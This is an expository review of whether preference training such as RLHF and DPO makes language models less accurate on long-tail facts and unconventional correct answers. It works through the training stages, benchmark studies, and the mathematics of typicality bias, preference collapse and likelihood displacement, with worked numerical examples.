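# Do preference-trained language models lose accuracy on rare facts and unconventional correct answers?

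## How preference training works, and what counts as a rare or unconventional truth

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by training such a model on a very large body of text, then adjusting it in several more rounds until it answers questions instead of merely continuing documents. At least one of those rounds uses judgements about which of two answers is better. The judgements come from paid workers, users or another language model, and developers rely on them because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer.

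Whether an answer looks good depends only partly on whether it is true. A rater who has never heard of the correct answer has little reason to choose it over a familiar wrong one. Preference training may therefore move models towards familiar answers and away from true ones that are obscure, contrary to common belief or unusual. Several other stages of training could produce the same errors, so the evidence is hard to interpret without knowing what each stage does.

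### From pretraining to a released assistant

Pretraining comes first, uses by far the most data, and produces the base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents it for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data and the intermediate versions (checkpoints) as well as the finished models. The developers trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, then on 100 billion more in a "midtraining" stage weighted towards code, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and then on a smaller set of long documents. At each position in the text, training raises the probability of the token that came next, by minimising −log p(next token | preceding text) summed over the whole corpus. This calculation gives false sentences the same weight as true ones, so a true statement gains probability only to the extent that the text repeats or supports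 it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps this objective but trains the model on prompts paired with example answers, which it learns to imitate. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an open recipe that starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, used about 939,000 prompts for SFT. Volunteers and paid experts wrote some of the answers, and other language models such as GPT-4o wrote many more. Each answer is only as accurate as its writer made it, and the model learns the writer's tone and format along with the content.

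Preference training comes after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score chosen answers above rejected ones. The assistant then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the SFT model as the reference point.

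Preference data is a weak signal of truth because raters only compare the answers they are shown. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer is "often not a globally correct answer" but only clearer, safer or less wrong than the alternatives. A pair can train the model even when both answers are false. If a question asks who won an award and both answers name the wrong person, the rater's choice teaches the model something about style or plausibility but nothing about who won. Lambert lists several known biases in such data, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting, particular openings and agreement with the user. The list does not include a preference for familiar answers, so evidence for that bias has to come from elsewhere.

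Many open research teams use a language model's judgements in place of human ones, according to Lambert, who also reports that as of 2026 no open model had come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The Tülu 3 team assembled 354,192 preference examples by comparing answers from its own SFT model with answers from other models. Experiments on open models therefore mostly concern machine preferences. The mix of human and machine judgements behind the leading commercial models is unknown.

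The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A checker replaces the reward model, and the language model receives a fixed reward when the checker confirms its answer is correct. In Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues applied RLVR to school arithmetic, harder mathematics and instructions with testable constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs. Ettinger and colleagues extended the reinforcement-learning stage to code and general chat. RLVR is the only stage that directly rewards correctness, but the Tülu 3 version contains no tasks about obscure facts, so it doesn't directly train the model to retain or state them.

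An instruct model, the kind that companies release for general use, has usually been through SFT, preference training and RLVR. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces 13 checkpoints of the smaller Olmo 3 model. Its Instruct version starts from the SFT checkpoint of a separate reasoning model, then receives about 2.2 million further SFT examples, some 260,000 preference pairs and finally RLVR. If Olmo 3 Instruct misses a fact that Olmo 3 Base gets right, any of these steps could be responsible. The base model has also seen instruction data and reasoning traces, which Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included in midtraining. A gap between the base and instruct models is therefore not enough to show an effect of preference training. A cleaner test compares the checkpoints just before and just after the preference stage, which the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 teams both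 released. Olmo 3 also has "RL-Zero" versions, which go directly from the base model to reinforcement learning without preference training.

### Three kinds of answer at risk

The phrase "rare or unconventional truth" covers three different things.

One kind of rare or unconventional truth is the long-tail fact, which concerns something the training text seldom mentions. For example, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, ask who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The answer, Michio Sugeno, is undisputed but appears in few documents. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, found no single agreed definition of the term, and they include small languages, local law, rare diseases and recent events. Most experiments use a narrower measure. Counting mentions in a corpus of trillions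 of tokens is laborious, so researchers commonly use Wikipedia page views as a stand-in, as Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024) explain in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*.

Another kind is the correct answer that contradicts common belief. The largest desert on Earth is Antarctica, though many people would say the Sahara. Many geography texts give the correct answer, but the false one may be more common still, or may seem more natural to a hurried rater. Page views don't help find such cases, because Antarctica is a well-known subject.

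An unconventional truth can also be an unusual answer to a question that has several correct ones. If a model is asked to name a fruit, for example, "apple" and "quince" are both correct. A model that now always says "apple" is still accurate but has lost variety, and a test that asks each question once and scores it right or wrong cannot detect that loss.

A rater who prefers familiar answers would affect accuracy differently in each case. Choosing "apple" over "quince" doesn't reward a false answer. Choosing the Sahara rewards an error that the rater could have avoided by looking it up. Most raters have no opinion about the Rosenblatt Award, so they must either check or go by how plausible the name sounds. A finding about questions like the fruit one is therefore poor evidence about questions like the award one, and vice versa.

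### Why rare facts are hard before any tuning

A few people, places and things appear constantly in web text, while most hardly ever appear. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) documents this pattern in the corpus behind OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Each mention of a fact slightly changes the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). The average change is therefore proportional to the fact's frequency, as Badhe and colleagues explain, and later changes from more common material can overwrite it. Training can also lower the model's loss more easily by teaching it a likely guess than by storing the fact. To adapt an example from Badhe and colleagues, "peasant" is a likely guess for the occupation of an obscure person born in eighteenth-century France. A model that has learned only the guess will give a fluent, typical and often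 false answer. The base model therefore already favours familiar answers before raters have judged any of its output.

The standard demonstration that language models are less accurate on rare facts is *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022). For trivia questions such as the birthplace of Dante, the researchers counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject and the answer, Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to above 55% on questions with about ten thousand. The counts are rough, since only about 60% of the documents in a manual check held any relevant information. Two further tests support a causal link. In the first, the researchers deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller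 model from scratch. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had once had many documents and barely moved on the rest, where there was little to lose. In the second, human annotators given the source text did best on the rare questions, which suggests that rare questions are not inherently harder.

Mallen and colleagues found a similar result in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). They built a test called PopQA and ranked its questions by the page views of their subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters was 15% accurate, and the much larger GPT-3 was 19% accurate. The larger model's improvement was almost entirely on popular facts. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts.

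The forecasts have not held up well, but the frequency effect persists. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) repeated the count for nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining text is entirely public. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answers appeared in more than fifty documents as on those whose answers appeared in one to five. Only the smallest model lacked this pattern, and it answered almost nothing correctly at any frequency. The largest language models now seem to store most of the encyclopaedic facts researchers have tested them on, including rare ones, so the difficulty has shifted to recalling them.

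### Stored, expressed, and with what confidence

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) test separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall it. One such fact is that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club. To test storage, they show the model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer would appear, then have it either complete the sentence or answer a question inserted there. The fact counts as encoded if, on at least one of these tasks, more than half of the gradable answers from eight attempts are right. To test recall, they ask four questions without the passage, two in the direction of the original sentence and two in reverse. The fact counts as known only if the model passes the same threshold on all four.

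The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts, but without reasoning before answering, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of the facts. Rarity affected recall much more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Among the facts it encoded, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning before answering narrowed this gap but did not close it.

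Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, since storage requires passing one task out of two and recall requires passing four out of four. That does not explain the gap between popular and rare facts, which are tested the same way. A more serious limit is that all the facts come from Wikipedia, where even an obscure subject has an article. Smaller models also encode fewer of the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model failed to encode 85% of them and the 27-billion-parameter model failed to encode 23%. Much of the experimental work on tuning uses models with about 27 billion parameters or fewer, so a wrong answer there may well mean that the model never encoded the fact.

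Calderon and colleagues did not compare any model before and after tuning, so their results do not show that tuning causes the recall gap, and there is evidence that the gap exists earlier. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions using different names for the same person or thing. Pythia-12B, a base model with no assistant training, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" when the question used his alias, Jack Back. Its answers switched between right and wrong in 23.7% of such pairs on an extended version of PopQA. A model's failure to express a fact it holds is therefore not proof that preference training did damage. Showing damage would require evidence that the training changes how often such failures happen.

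A model's confidence is separate from whether it has stored a fact and whether it expresses it. A model may correctly name Michio Sugeno but attach the wrong degree of certainty, or name someone else and sound sure. Wei and colleagues measure confidence either by asking the model for a percentage or by asking the same question 100 times and counting how often the most common answer appears. Calibration is how closely these figures match the actual rate of correct answers. If a well-calibrated model says "75%" on each of a thousand questions, about 750 of its answers should be right.

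### Greedy decoding, random sampling and pass@k

Whether a stored fact appears also depends on how the software picks an answer from the model's probabilities. Suppose a model is asked who won the 2010 award and gives 30% probability to Sugeno (the correct answer), 60% to a more famous researcher, and 10% to other names. For simplicity, treat each name as one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it outputs the famous name every time and is never right. Random sampling picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so it is right 30% of the time.

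Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single question where each draw is right with probability p, the expected value is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3 and ten draws, this is 97%, so the model almost always names the correct award at least once in ten samples, even though its greedy answer is wrong.

Suppose a round of tuning then sharpens the distribution, making likely answers likelier and unlikely ones rarer without changing their order. The famous name rises to 94% and Sugeno falls to 6%. The greedy score is still zero, so an ordinary benchmark shows no change, but pass@10 falls to 46%. With a hundred draws it would be back above 99%, because the model still has the fact. Many systems also cut off the unlikely end of the distribution. A common method, nucleus sampling, keeps only the likeliest tokens that together reach a set share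 of the probability, often 90%. Before the sharpening, both names survive this cut. Afterwards, the famous name reaches 90% alone, so no number of draws will produce Sugeno.

High pass@k doesn't prove knowledge either, because a model that guesses at random will eventually hit the right answer to a question with only a dozen plausible ones.

### What PopQA and the two SimpleQA tests ask

PopQA contains about 14,000 questions. Mallen and colleagues took facts of 16 types from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into questions with fixed templates, such as "What is David Guetta's occupation?" An answer counts as correct if any part of it exactly matches any answer on the accepted list. A reply that mentions three occupations therefore has more chances to be marked correct than a one-word reply, which matters when comparing a base model that gives short answers with an assistant that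 gives long ones. Guessing also works on some question types. For example, models often answer "red" when asked for the colour of something. On those questions, a tendency to give the typical answer can raise the score.

SimpleQA, a test built by Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, has 4,326 questions, each with a single answer that should never change. One paid trainer wrote each question and a second answered it independently, and the team kept the question only if their answers agreed. The team estimated the remaining error rate at about 3%. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the share correct among all questions and the share correct among those attempted. In the original results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and skipped 35%, while GPT-4o answered 38.2% correctly and skipped 1%. Their overall scores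 were close, at 35.0 and 38.4, so a reader can't tell from that score alone whether a model is more cautious or knows less.

The original SimpleQA had some wrong answers, too many questions about dates, and 119 questions on when various Colombian municipalities were founded. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) removed near-duplicates, balanced topics and checked sources against each other, which left 1,000 questions. They also allowed a range for numerical answers, but kept the same three grades and the same formula for the main score. Leading models have improved quickly on the new version. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 54.5% accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

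Neither version sorts its questions by popularity, as PopQA does, or focuses on questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, as another test, TruthfulQA, does. The questions are also a biased sample. A question entered SimpleQA only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's models was wrong, and the Google team favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all missed. These models are tuned assistants, so comparing one of them with its own base model on questions picked for its failures would bias the result against the assistant.

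A model's willingness to answer can affect its test score more than anything else. The research institute Epoch AI reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that, in its own runs of the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of questions when shown only the question, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding an instruction to give a single best guess, with no penalty for being wrong. Among the models it retested, average refusals fell from 15% of questions to under 1%, and it withdrew the earlier scores.

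## What the mathematics of preference training predicts

If RLHF worked perfectly, a short formula would give the probability of every answer in the finished model. The formula predicts what happens to a rare correct answer that raters fail to recognise, and how strongly raters would have to prefer that answer for the model to give it. Real training only approximates this ideal, so experiments are needed to check the predictions.

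### The objective and its solution

RLHF aims to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The prompt is x, and y is a complete answer. The model in training is π, and π(y | x) is the probability that it answers x with y. The reward model's score is r(x, y), and E[…] is the average over answers drawn from π. The reference model, π_ref, is usually the SFT checkpoint where training starts, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π_ref.

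Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. To estimate it, one draws an answer from π, divides its probability under π by its probability under π_ref, takes the logarithm, and averages over many draws. The result is zero if the two models agree exactly and large if π often produces answers that are very improbable under π_ref.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the work that introduced DPO, give the known solution:

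π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. π* maximizes the objective, because the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*.

For any two answers a and b to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

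π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

The final odds are the starting odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on the difference in reward. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* adopts this interpretation.

Developers usually fit the reward model on the assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, that r(a) − r(b) is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks a over b. If 80% of raters pick a, the odds are 4 to 1 and the difference is ln 4, or about 1.39. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, the factor is 4 to the tenth power, or about a million. A model that was equally likely to give either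 answer before this training would then give answer a 99.9999% of the time.

### Adding a preference for familiar answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add typicality bias to this picture. They assume that the reward has two parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

The first part, r_true, is how well the answer does its job. The second is a bonus for sounding familiar, with the model's own log probability as the measure of familiarity. A positive α means that raters favour the more typical of two equally good answers. Dividing the reward by β and taking the exponential turns the bonus into π_ref raised to the power α/β. Multiplying by the π_ref already in the solution gives

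π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the probabilities are again scaled to sum to 1. When α is positive, γ is greater than 1 and the reference distribution becomes sharper.

Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two terms, which shows where γ comes from. The first term rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers, and the second rewards it for giving answers that are likely under π_ref. Both have weight β, and with an unbiased reward they balance, leaving the reference odds unchanged. The raters' bias adds α to the second term's weight only, so the ratio of the second weight to the first becomes (β + α)/β, which is γ.

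Because β is small, a slight bias can have a large effect. If α = β = 0.1, then γ = 2. Raters with this bias, choosing between two equally good answers, would pick the one that is twice as probable under the reference model 51.7% of the time. Distinguishing that rate from an even split would take several thousand comparisons, yet the bias doubles the odds in the finished model from 2:1 to 4:1. Zhang and colleagues estimate α at about 0.6, but their estimate can't be used directly in the expression for γ, because they use the average log probability per token and the formula needs the log probability of the whole answer.

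### The award question again

The earlier question about the 2010 Rosenblatt Award works as an example if the last 10% goes to a single name. Raters don't know who won, so r_true is the same for all three names. The solution then raises each probability to the power γ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

| Answer | Reference model | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous researcher (wrong) | 60% | 78% | 94% |
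| Michio Sugeno (right) | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Other name (wrong) | 10% | 2% | under 1% |

At γ = 2, the squared probabilities are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which sum to 0.46, so the probability of the right name falls from 0.30 to 0.09/0.46, or about 0.20. The chance of seeing that name at least once in ten samples falls from 97% to 89%. The last column matches the sharpening in the earlier example of greedy decoding and pass@k.

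Raters who know something about the award can reverse this. Without typicality bias, the right answer overtakes the famous one once its reward lead exceeds β ln 2, enough to cancel the starting odds of 2 to 1. With the bias at γ = 2, those odds become 4 to 1, and the lead in r_true must exceed β ln 4. At β = 0.1, these thresholds are about 0.07 and 0.14. If 60% of raters picked Sugeno over the famous name despite their bias, training would multiply his starting odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, putting him ahead by 29 to 1. In this model, typicality bias decides the outcome only when raters have almost no information about which answer is right. That is most likely to happen with long-tail facts, unless raters look them up.

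Preference training can also change a model's top answer from right to wrong when most raters share a misconception. Sharpening alone cannot do this to a complete answer. Suppose 70% of raters choose the Sahara over Antarctica as the largest desert. They are misjudging correctness, so the error reduces the model's accuracy even when α is zero. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds in favour of the Sahara by about 4,800, so a reference model that preferred Antarctica by 10 to 1 would become a model that prefers the Sahara by 480 to 1.

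### When sharpening costs accuracy

As in the earlier example, sharpening keeps the answers in the same order of probability. If r_true is equal across them, the most likely answer remains the most likely, and the model loses accuracy on the award question only under random sampling.

The same sharpening helps when the right answer is already the most probable. With the two probabilities swapped, so that the right name starts at 60% and the wrong one at 30%, γ = 2 raises the right name to 78%. On a test where 80% of the questions are like this and 20% are like the award question, accuracy under random sampling rises from 54% to about 67%, but accuracy on the award-type questions falls from 30% to 20%. A developer who looked only at the average would see an improvement. Detecting the loss requires scores broken down by rarity or, better, by whether the reference model already ranked the right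 answer first.

The guarantee about the top answer has two gaps. First, it applies to exact strings, and a fact can have several wordings. Suppose three wordings of the right answer have 20% probability each and a single wording of a wrong answer has 40%. The right answer leads by 60% to 40% in total. Squaring gives each right wording 0.04 and the wrong one 0.16, so after rescaling the wrong answer leads by 57% to 43%. Second, greedy decoding chooses one token at a time, so its output can change too. If the right wordings share a first token that the wrong one lacks, greedy decoding would choose that token before training and the wrong answer's first token afterwards.

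The other gap is that the derivation uses π_ref both as the starting point for training and as the measure of what raters find familiar. In practice, training usually starts from the SFT model, while *Verbalized Sampling* measures familiarity with a base model. If SFT has made the right answer slightly more likely but the base model still strongly favours the popular wrong one, the bias can make the wrong one more likely again. For example, if the right and wrong answers have probabilities of 48% and 42% under the SFT model and 30% and 60% under the base model, and α = β, the wrong answer ends up 1.75 times as likely as the right one. What raters find familiar may also differ from what any language model finds probable.

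### Preference collapse

A model can lose less common answers even when the reward model represents raters' preferences perfectly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse. In its example of a milder case, people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, but the model expresses that preference as 90% to 10%.

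In Xiao and colleagues' argument, with two answers and β = 1, the trained model's odds are the reference model's odds times the raters' odds. If raters prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30% and the reference model is evenly split, the trained model matches the raters. If the reference model already favours apples by 80% to 20%, the odds are 4 × 7/3, or about 90% to 10%. If it favours apples by 99% to 1%, the result is 99.6%. The reference model can also outweigh the majority of raters. If it favours oranges by 99% to 1%, apples end up at about 2%. This happens because the KL term keeps the trained model close to a reference model that nobody had checked against the raters' preferences. Xiao and colleagues show that a family of alternatives to KL divergence has the same flaw.

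Lowering β reduces the reference model's influence but magnifies the raters' majority. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, a 70/30 preference becomes 99.98% to 0.02%. No value of β reproduces the raters' proportions in general, because that requires both β = 1 and an even reference model, and pretrained models are rarely even. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model's preference within a pair was often close to 0% or 100%, while the reward model's preferences were much more spread out. They suspect that differences in length partly explain this, since each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. The reference model's preferences may be less lopsided for short factual answers of similar length.

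Whether collapse is harmful depends on the question. A model that gives only the majority view on fruit or politics misrepresents people. But when a question has one true answer, the model shouldn't reproduce the raters' split. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe, which a model should know about but shouldn't assert in half of its replies. Turning a 70% majority into near certainty improves accuracy if the majority is right. Slocum and colleagues also note that some extra weight on the majority can remove random error, much as a vote does. Collapse reduces factual accuracy on questions where most raters are wrong, or where they have no real opinion and the reference model favours a falsehood.

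### Is the KL penalty to blame?

Xiao et al. and Slocum et al. both attribute the loss of variety to the KL term. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the pursuit of reward itself, which the KL term "merely opposes". The two accounts are compatible. Without the KL term, the best strategy is to give only the highest-scoring answer, even if raters preferred it by 51% to 49%. With the KL term, every answer possible under the reference model keeps some probability, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves for a general version of the objective. This prevents total collapse, but it doesn't preserve the raters' proportions, and the probability an answer keeps can be far too small to matter.

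GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual settings define a target with a single peak, so a model that solves the problem correctly loses variety. For example, with β = 0.001, a reward lead of 0.1 makes one answer about 10^43 times likelier than another that started equally likely. Which answer ends up more likely depends on β as well as on the rewards. In one of their simulations, an answer with reward 1.0 was less probable under the reference model than an answer with reward 0.75. The formula predicts that the higher-reward answer becomes the more likely one only when β is below about 0.13, and in the simulation this happened as they lowered β from 0.15 to 0.10.

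The other part of their case concerns equal rewards, as in RLVR, where every correct answer scores 1. The reward factor then cancels, and correct answers keep the odds they had relative to each other in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Training cannot raise "quince" relative to "apple" if both are correct, but the target doesn't lower it either. If "apple" was twice as likely as "quince" before training, it should still be twice as likely afterwards, and both should become more likely as wrong answers disappear. The target has a single peak only if the reference model already heavily favored one correct answer over the others.

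Their own experiment suggests that training can lose more variety than the target requires. They rewarded Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for producing either 1 or 2. With the standard method, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the base model favoured. The runs that settled on 2 cannot have reached the optimum, which never reverses the base model's ranking of equally rewarded answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a likely reason. Under right-or-wrong scoring, always saying 1, always saying 2 and any mixture of the two all earn the full reward. When β is small, little pulls the model back once chance has moved it towards one number.

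### Likelihood displacement in DPO

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same closed-form solution, so in the ideal case it has the same optimum as RLHF. Its loss for a pair with preferred answer y_w and rejected answer y_l is

−log σ(β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)])

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. It falls whenever the preferred answer gains relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a drop in the preferred answer's probability during such training likelihood displacement.

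In the award question, this could hurt a rare fact even when the preference label is right. Suppose Sugeno is the preferred answer, the obscure wrong name is the rejected one, and the famous researcher is not in the pair. Training might lower Sugeno's probability from 30% to 15% and the obscure name's from 10% to 1%. The loss falls because the ratio between them rises from 3 to 15, but the famous researcher's probability rises to 84%.

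Razin and colleagues produced this kind of shift by training three small models (OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B) on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred and rejected answers were single tokens. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. The preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run. Some of these losses were harmless. In Llama-3-8B, "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 after training to prefer it to "No", but the tokens that became more likely were variants such as "yes".

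The analysis attributes the effect to similarity between the preferred and rejected answers. If the model represents them in nearly the same way, lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers that of the preferred one. Two sentences that differ only in the name of a prize-winner may well be this similar, although the experiments did not include factual questions of that kind.

A related process favours answers that are already likely. A language model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Taken alone, a training step against a rejected token raises the score of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability. The score of a famous name at 60% therefore rises twice as much as that of the right name at 30%, and the gap between them widens. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes this as the squeezing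 effect and finds that it is stronger when the rejected answer was already improbable. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces it in logistic regression, a far simpler model, so it doesn't depend on anything specific to language. The result resembles sharpening, but it can happen even when raters have no bias towards familiar answers.

### Where real training departs from the formula

Developers rarely train to the optimum. Xiao and colleagues note that OpenAI appears to stop RLHF early to limit the harm from over-optimising the reward. Stopping early leaves the model closer to its starting point, so the distortion in practice is smaller than the extreme ratios above suggest. Some distortion remains because training still moves the model towards the same optimum. Stopping early can also prevent an improvement when raters favour a rare correct answer, because training may end before that answer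 becomes more likely than the popular one.

The formula also assumes that every possible answer is scored, whereas reinforcement learning scores only the answers that the model generates. A correct answer with a probability of 0.1% has about a 6% chance of appearing in 64 samples. If it never appears, the reward model cannot reward it, however large its lead would have been. The break-even thresholds are therefore too optimistic for very rare facts. Not every implementation optimises the KL term in the formula, either. GX-Chen and colleagues cite evidence that GRPO, the most common algorithm for RLVR, may in effect penalise the divergence in the opposite direction. That penalty leads to a different solution, but equally rewarded answers still keep their reference odds.

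Collecting more preference data would reduce random errors in the reward model, but it would not remove typicality bias, which comes from the raters, or preference collapse, which comes from the training objective. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) show in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that supervised fine-tuning (SFT), by contrast, has no built-in tendency to narrow a model's answers, and that with enough examples the variety of the answers approaches that of the examples. If the examples lack variety, SFT alone can make a model's answers less varied.

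These calculations all give the probability that a model produces an answer, but they don't show whether it still stores the fact. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning disturbs earlier knowledge less than SFT does, because it adjusts answers the model already produces instead of training it to imitate outside examples. On that view, a rare fact that disappears from a model's answers during RLHF is more likely to be suppressed than erased.

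The formula also treats each prompt separately, as if training on one question did not affect the answers to others. Real models use the same parameters for every question, and preference datasets contain few questions about obscure awards. Most of the effect on such facts must therefore come from training on other prompts, and the formula does not predict the size or direction of that effect.

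## Do raters and reward models favour familiar answers?

Under the sharpening formula, a model's answers become more typical only if α, the raters' bonus for familiar text, is above zero. For ordinary assistant answers, a direct estimate of α from human ratings is above zero. That estimate doesn't cover rare facts specifically, so the argument about them depends on studies of whether raters and reward models can recognise a true answer.

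### The HelpSteer estimate

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues looked for typicality bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers, matching answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating. They computed each answer's average log probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and used a regression to test whether the difference within a pair predicted which answer raters found more helpful. The regression coefficient is their estimate of α.

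The typicality coefficient was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. In the fitted model, an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival wins about 59% of the time. The researchers also fitted all 28,283 available pairs, adjusting for differences in correctness, and got coefficients of 0.46 and 0.49. In this full set, an answer one standard deviation more typical wins about 64% of the time. The win rate is higher despite the smaller coefficients because the answers differ more in probability. This preference for typical answers is consistent with older psychological findings that people like what they have met before and tend to believe text that is easy to process.

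A second check covered four preference datasets and five smaller base models. For 2,500 pairs from each dataset, the researchers counted how often each base model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This happened in 56–62% of pairs on three of the datasets and 52–56% on the fourth, which consists of human judgements of summaries. The margin of error at this sample size is about two percentage points, so the lowest result, 51.6%, could be chance. The check also does not control for correctness. A base model that has learned anything about good writing or true statements should agree with raters more than half the time, even if the raters have no bias towards familiar text.

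### Limits of the estimate

The HelpSteer correctness scores are human judgements too, and they may contain the bias that the test is meant to isolate. If a rater marks an obscure true answer as wrong because it looks unfamiliar, the pair no longer has matching scores and drops out of the main test, so the estimate misses the most harmful form of the bias. The estimate could also be too high. Two answers with the same score can differ in accuracy, and if the more probable one is more accurate, some of the apparent preference for typical text is a preference for accuracy.

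There is evidence that raters struggle to judge correctness separately from their general impression of an answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed crowdworkers some answers with a different prompt from the one the model had answered. Changing the prompt does not affect whether the facts in an answer are true, and the instructions told raters to judge the facts regardless of the request, but raters still marked these answers as factually wrong more often.

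The main regression also doesn't control for length or formatting, because typicality is its only predictor. If raters like long, neatly organised answers and such answers are easy for base models to predict, the typicality coefficient will include some of that preference.

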